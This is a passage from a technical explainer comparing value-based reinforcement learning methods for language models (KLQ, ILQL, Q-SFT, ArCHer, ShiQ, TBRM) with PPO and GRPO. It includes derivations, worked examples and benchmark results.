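At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't improve the sum, so the derivative with respect to each token's probability must be the same. That derivative is $Q(s,a) - \tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tau$. The first two terms therefore give the same number for every token in the state, and this number is the state value $V(s)$. Rearranging gives

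$$Q(s,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s).$$

A token is worth more than the state value if the best policy makes it more likely than the reference model does. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the state value must be

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

In the Australian example, suppose the reference model continues "It is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, and the rewards are 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". With a strong penalty of $\tau = 0.5$, the state value is 0.788 and the best policy writes "Canberra" with probability 0.917. The formula recovers both action values, since $0.5 \log(0.917/0.6) + 0.788 = 1$ and $0.5 \log(0.083/0.4) + 0.788 \approx 0$.

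The state value is a soft version of Q-learning's maximum. It approaches the highest action value as $\tau$ shrinks and the reference model's average as $\tau$ grows. It also weights each token by its probability under the reference model, which gives some protection against nonsense tokens with overestimated values. If a nonsense token has a reference probability of $10^{-8}$ and "Canberra" has one of 0.6, the nonsense token's estimated value must be higher by $\tau \log(0.6/10^{-8}) \approx 17.9\tau$ before the policy prefers it. This margin is 0.90 for $\tau = 0.05$ and 0.18 for $\tau = 0.01$. In the earlier example of extrapolation over a large vocabulary, the most overestimated token exceeded "Canberra" by about 0.3, so the policy would still have preferred "Canberra" with $\tau = 0.05$ but not with $\tau = 0.01$.

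The formula also shows why a language model's logits, the token scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, can serve as action values. Dividing the formula by $\tau$ shows that a model has the best policy if its logits are $Q(s,a)/\tau + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. These logits are exact action values for a rescaled problem, in which the reward for each token is divided by $\tau$ and $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ is then added. The matching state value is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. One network can therefore provide the policy, the action values and the state values without a new output layer.

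A pretrained model's logits are still poor action values at the start of training. Adding 5 to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining determines the differences between logits but not their overall level, which the state values depend on. Brown and colleagues' KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) learns this level separately. It defines $Q_\theta(s,a)$ by the formula above, with the pretrained model as the initial policy and a new output for $V_\theta(s)$. At the start, the log-ratio is zero, so every token in a state has the same action value and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

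### Value updates that act like policy updates

KLQ minimizes the squared error $(Q_\theta(s,a) - \hat{G})^2$, where $\hat{G}$ estimates the return by combining actual rewards with the values of later states, much as GAE does. KLQ has no separate policy objective. Raising a token's action value relative to the state value automatically raises the token's probability.

This looks very different from a policy gradient, but Schulman, Chen and Abbeel showed in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) that the two are closely related. Treat $\hat{G}$ as fixed and average the gradient of half the squared error over tokens sampled from the current policy. The result is

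$$-\tau\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{G} - V)\nabla \log \pi\big] - \tau \nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + (V - \hat{V})\nabla V,$$

where $\hat{V} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{G}] - \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The large bracket is an ordinary policy gradient with a reference-model penalty, and the last term trains the state value as PPO trains its critic. A gradient step on action values is therefore a policy-gradient step and a critic step at once.

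The derivation relies on $\nabla \log \pi$ averaging to zero under the current policy. This no longer holds for the existing samples once the policy changes, so the equivalence requires new samples after every gradient step. KLQ takes several steps on each batch, so it is not fully equivalent to a policy gradient method.

Brown and colleagues prove a second equivalence, which covers a complete update instead of a single gradient step. Suppose each update moves the action values only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from their old values to the new estimates. The resulting policy is then the one that maximises

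$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[r\,\hat{A}\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta = \tau\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $r$ is the probability ratio. This is nearly the version of PPO that uses a KL penalty in place of clipping. Caution about changing the values acts as a penalty on leaving the previous policy.

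To see why, substitute the partly updated values into the formula for the best policy. The exponential turns an average of values into a product of probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{old}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat{Q}/\tau}\big)^{\alpha},$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the average of the new estimates for each token. The new policy is a compromise between the old one and the one that the new estimates alone would recommend. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration also mixes two policies, but it averages their probabilities, which a single network generally can't reproduce. Averaging log-probabilities only requires a change in the logits.

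With $\tau = 0.05$, and with the old policy and the reference model both giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, accurate estimates lead to these updates:

| $\alpha$ | Penalty towards the previous policy, $\beta$ | New probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Practically 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.99997 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.917 |

The last row gives the same probability as $\tau = 0.5$, because both penalties pull towards the same policy here and their strengths add to 0.5. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ allows a very large change in one update, although it sounds cautious.

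The result holds only if training finds the exact minimum of the squared error, the states come from the old policy, and the data covers every state and action. A neural network trained for a few steps meets these conditions only approximately. The KL divergence towards the old policy also runs in the opposite direction from PPO's, and the targets for the state value differ slightly from those of a normal critic. The theorem concerns the penalty version of PPO, so it doesn't directly explain clipping.

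### KLQ and PPO on the same fresh data

Brown and colleagues tested KLQ against PPO on summarising Reddit posts and responding in dialogue. Both methods started from Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and trained on 75,000 responses. Each batch contained 192 new responses, which the optimiser used for four gradient steps. The comparison therefore tests the effect of learning action values, as KLQ does, from data as recent as PPO's.

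KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards, although KLQ sometimes lagged slightly on dialogue. They also moved about equally far from the reference model for a given reward, and took the same time to train (5 hours and 16 minutes each on summarisation). The experiments used the default settings of a software library, which its developers had tuned for PPO. In runs with other learning rates, KLQ seemed less affected than PPO, but the curves were noisy.

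KLQ trained stably without clipping and with $\alpha = 1$, which makes the theoretical penalty for moving away from the previous policy zero. Four small steps on fresh data evidently kept the policy close enough to the previous one. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that switching off PPO's clipping barely mattered in a similar setting. Because the experiments used only $\alpha = 1$, they don't test the theorem's most interesting prediction, that a smaller $\alpha$ should behave like a stronger trust region.

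When GPT-4o mini judged the responses, KLQ's won more often than PPO's at every penalty strength on both tasks. However, each comparison used only 32 prompts. GPT-4o mini judged each pair in both orders, so the 64 resulting verdicts were not independent. If the methods were equally good, the win rate over 32 independent prompts would vary with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Brown and colleagues report 80% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. KLQ's consistent lead is encouraging, but it needs a larger test, especially as the reward model's scores showed no clear difference between the methods.

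They also found that $\lambda = 0.95$ worked about as well as any value for KLQ, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best for PPO. Bootstrapping from the state value therefore did no obvious harm. This is evidence that learning action values doesn't by itself make training unstable, at least for short responses and a small model.

### Why the loss accepts old responses

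The formula for $Q$ holds for every token, including those that the best policy rarely chooses. In a language model, the next state is certain once the token is known, so $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the token's reward plus $V(s_{t+1})$. Substituting one token after another along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with total reward $R(y)$ gives

$$V(x) = R(y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

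Under the best policy, this equation holds for every possible response, regardless of which policy generated it. In the example with $\tau = 0.5$, the right-hand side after "It is" equals $1 - 0.212 = 0.788$ for "Canberra" and $0 + 0.788 = 0.788$ for "Sydney". The equation would still hold for responses from an old policy that nearly always wrote "Sydney", although those responses would make an ordinary multi-step target too low.

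Path consistency learning (Nachum et al., 2017) trains a model by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of such equations. It uses no importance weights, so it avoids their high variance on long responses.

This kind of loss can also avoid the divergence in the earlier two-state example. There, each update moved the first state's value, $w$, towards a fixed target of $1.98w$, which multiplied $w$ by 1.098. If gradient descent also acts on the target, it minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.98w)^2$. With the same learning rate of 0.1, each update then multiplies $w$ by 0.904, so $w$ shrinks towards the correct value of zero.

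Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed this approach, Bellman residual minimisation, in 1985. Its main weakness is that it biases the values when the same action can lead to different states, because the squared difference then counts the randomness as error. This doesn't happen within a response, but it can happen in a conversation, where a person's reply is unpredictable.

Old data still bias the gradient while the state value is wrong. *Le Critique* (2026), which trains critics for language models, notes that an imperfect baseline makes a policy gradient noisier but leaves it unbiased. The same is true of the squared loss when the samples are fresh, because the error in $V$ multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$, which averages to zero. Over stored responses $\nabla \log \pi$ doesn't average to zero, so the error in $V$ changes the expected gradient. If $V$ is too low, every stored response looks better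 than expected and the loss raises the probability of whatever text is in the data, while a $V$ that is too high lowers it.

### Fixed datasets and conversations

Early value-based methods for language models were mostly designed for cases where new samples are hard to collect. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) divides these methods into those that train the language model itself as a value function and those that use a separate value function to adjust the model's choices.

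Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, belongs to the second group. It learns from a fixed dataset and never takes a maximum over the vocabulary. Instead it fits the state value to the action values of tokens that appear in the data, with the loss

$$\big|\kappa - \mathbf{1}[u < 0]\big|\, u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

If $\kappa = 0.5$, $V$ is the average action value in the data. A larger $\kappa$ penalises $V$ more for being too low than for being too high, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best action in the data. Suppose that in the data "It is" is followed by "Canberra" 60% of the time, with value 1, and by "Sydney" 40% of the time, with value 0. The fitted value is 0.60 for $\kappa = 0.5$, 0.93 for $\kappa = 0.9$ and 0.99 for $\kappa = 0.99$. Tokens that never appear in the data can't affect the fitted value, even if their own values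 are overestimated.

ILQL then trains $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the next state's value, with an extra term that keeps the values of unseen tokens low. During generation, ILQL adds scaled action values to the model's logits, which makes tokens with higher values more likely. This leaves the pretrained policy unchanged, but the value function must also run during generation. $Q^\sharp$, a later method, steers a frozen model in the same way and learns its action values by predicting the whole distribution of returns.

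Q-SFT (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) belongs to the first group. It recasts Q-learning as a modified form of supervised fine-tuning in which the token probabilities encode action values. This addresses the starting-point problem because the network keeps its pretrained output layer, with no new value output, and trains on a loss similar to its pretraining loss.

ArCHer (2024) divides a conversation into two levels. A critic learns the value of complete utterances from a replay buffer, and a policy gradient uses the critic's advantages to train the tokens within each utterance. Because the critic evaluates the current policy, it doesn't need a maximum over all possible utterances, which are too numerous to list. Bootstrapping also has to pass rewards back across only a few turns rather than hundreds of tokens. ArCHer learns values from old data, as Q-learning can, but trains its policy directly,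 as PPO does.

### ShiQ

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn et al., 2025), short for "shifted Q", returns to using the logits as action values. It avoids the usual target network because that would be a third large model in memory, beside the one in training and the reference model. It also needs no separate critic.

ShiQ first deals with the arbitrary level of the pretrained logits. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already the best policy, so training should not change it. But a plain Q-learning loss on its logits would still be above zero, because the levels in successive states don't match. The resulting updates would correct the levels and probably disturb the policy in the process. ShiQ avoids this by measuring each state value relative to the reference model's.

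The other problem is slow credit. A one-step loss passes the final reward back only one token per update, so a 500-token response needs about 500 updates before the reward reaches its first token. ShiQ applies the equation for complete responses at every position instead. For a single final reward, its loss is

$$\sum_t \Big(R(y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_{\ge t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t})} - \tau\big(v(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\Big)^2,$$

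where $y_{\ge t}$ is the response from token $t$ onwards, given the text before it, and $v$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the logarithms of the summed exponentials of the two models' logits. This sum over the vocabulary is ShiQ's soft maximum. The reward now reaches every token in the first update.

Clavier and colleagues prove that the best policy is the only minimum of the loss if the data cover every response the reference model could write. No real dataset comes close to this, so the proof is better evidence that the loss is well designed than that any particular training run will find the best policy.

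ShiQ was tested on fixed datasets with Cohere's 7-billion-parameter R7B model. On data about helpful and harmless answers, it reached about the same reward as contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), an earlier offline method. DPO and direct reward optimisation (DRO), another offline method, reached a narrower range of rewards. ShiQ learns from individually scored responses, whereas CoPG and DPO need pairs. But CoPG doesn't learn token-level action values, so its similar performance suggests that single-turn tasks don't require them.

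ShiQ did better than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns. ShiQ could use the reward for each turn, while the other methods used only the total. This advantage was clearer in a small grid world where the agent could collect a reward of 4 on the way and 3 at the end. Only ShiQ consistently learned to collect both. When the entire reward came at the end, all the methods reached the goal.

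ShiQ shows that value learning from old data can work on a model of useful size. Its experiments include neither PPO nor GRPO, and Clavier and colleagues list training with new responses as future work, so the paper doesn't show how much worse, if at all, this performs than online training.

### Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, provide that missing comparison. Their method (TBRM) is even simpler than ShiQ, with one squared error for the whole response:

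$$\Big(v(x) + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{R(y)}{\tau}\Big)^2.$$

Here $v(x)$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits at the prompt. The state values within the response cancel, so this soft maximum appears only once. TBRM has no critic, target network, clipping or importance weights. Unlike GRPO, it can learn from a single response per prompt.

The method provably approaches the best policy using data from any policy, provided the network can represent the correct action values. The loss from using old data depends on how well the data cover individual states and tokens. This is a theoretical advantage over full importance weighting, where the loss depends on a product of ratios over the response. But the bound also grows with the number of parameters divided by the number of responses. For 7 billion parameters and even a million responses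 of 2,048 tokens, it is far larger than any possible reward, so like the trust-region bounds it can't guarantee success in practice.

They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Averaging their results over six benchmarks gives:

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
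| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM's average score was about 1 point higher in each like-for-like comparison, though PPO scored higher on AIME 2024 with the larger model (25.4% against 24.1%). TBRM's savings in memory and training time were clearer. With one response per prompt, it used a third less memory than PPO and trained 1.3 times faster. It also trained 3.1 times faster than GRPO with four responses per prompt, but its average score was about 1 point lower.

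Yuan, Chen and colleagues call TBRM an off-policy algorithm, and in theory it is. In their experiments, however, each update used only new responses generated by the current policy, so the results don't show how TBRM would perform on old data.

TBRM's results may not be strong evidence about value learning either. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel's result implies that the first gradient step on fresh responses is, on average, a policy-gradient step with a reference-model penalty, plus a step that trains the state value. If training takes one step per batch, TBRM is close to REINFORCE with a baseline computed from the model's own logits. Ahmadian and colleagues found that such simple methods could beat PPO, so learning action values may not be the reason for TBRM's small lead.

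The penalty was also very weak, at $\tau = 0.002$. If a correct answer earns 1, it counts as 500 in the loss, so $v(x)$ would have to rise to nearly 500 for a prompt the model can solve. The state value is likely to be far off for much of training. This error only adds noise when the samples are fresh, but with stored responses it would push their probabilities up whether they were right or wrong. Testing TBRM on old data would probably require a better starting value, such as ShiQ's.

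*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (October 2026), a successor to TBRM, adds the RLOO baseline and hindsight relabelling, which treats an unsuccessful response as a successful attempt at a different goal. The baseline makes the method less simple than TBRM because it needs more than one response per prompt.

### Large models and long tasks

None of these experiments shows a value-based method matching well-tuned PPO or GRPO on a large model. KLQ was tested on a model with 1 billion parameters and TBRM on models with at most 7 billion, with short responses and mostly recommended settings for the baselines. ByteDance used VC-PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on responses of up to 16,000 tokens. A value-based method could do equally well at that size, but the published comparisons don't show whether it would.

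Some developers doubt that learned values can be made reliable. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) leaves PPO-style critics out of its analysis because finding a general and scalable way to train them proved "inherently difficult (if not impossible)". TBRM and ShiQ remove the separate critic, but they still depend on state values, which they compute from the logits. VC-PPO's results suggest that this doubt is too broad, since careful pretraining made its critic useful on long responses.

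Researchers have little reason to switch to off-policy value methods for single-turn mathematics, because a model can generate new answers with little compute, a program can check them, and GRPO needs no learned values. Brown and colleagues chose not to reuse old responses for a similar reason, saying that generation is not usually the bottleneck. It is more often the bottleneck in long reasoning, where waiting for the slowest responses can take up most of the training time.

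The case for value-based methods is stronger when an agent acts over many turns, receives rewards along the way and can't easily repeat the interaction. Stored conversations are then valuable, and a single score for the whole episode doesn't show which turns went well. ShiQ's function-calling results fit this description. A fair comparison with PPO or GRPO would give the policy-gradient method the same turn-by-turn rewards, because much of ShiQ's advantage may come from them.
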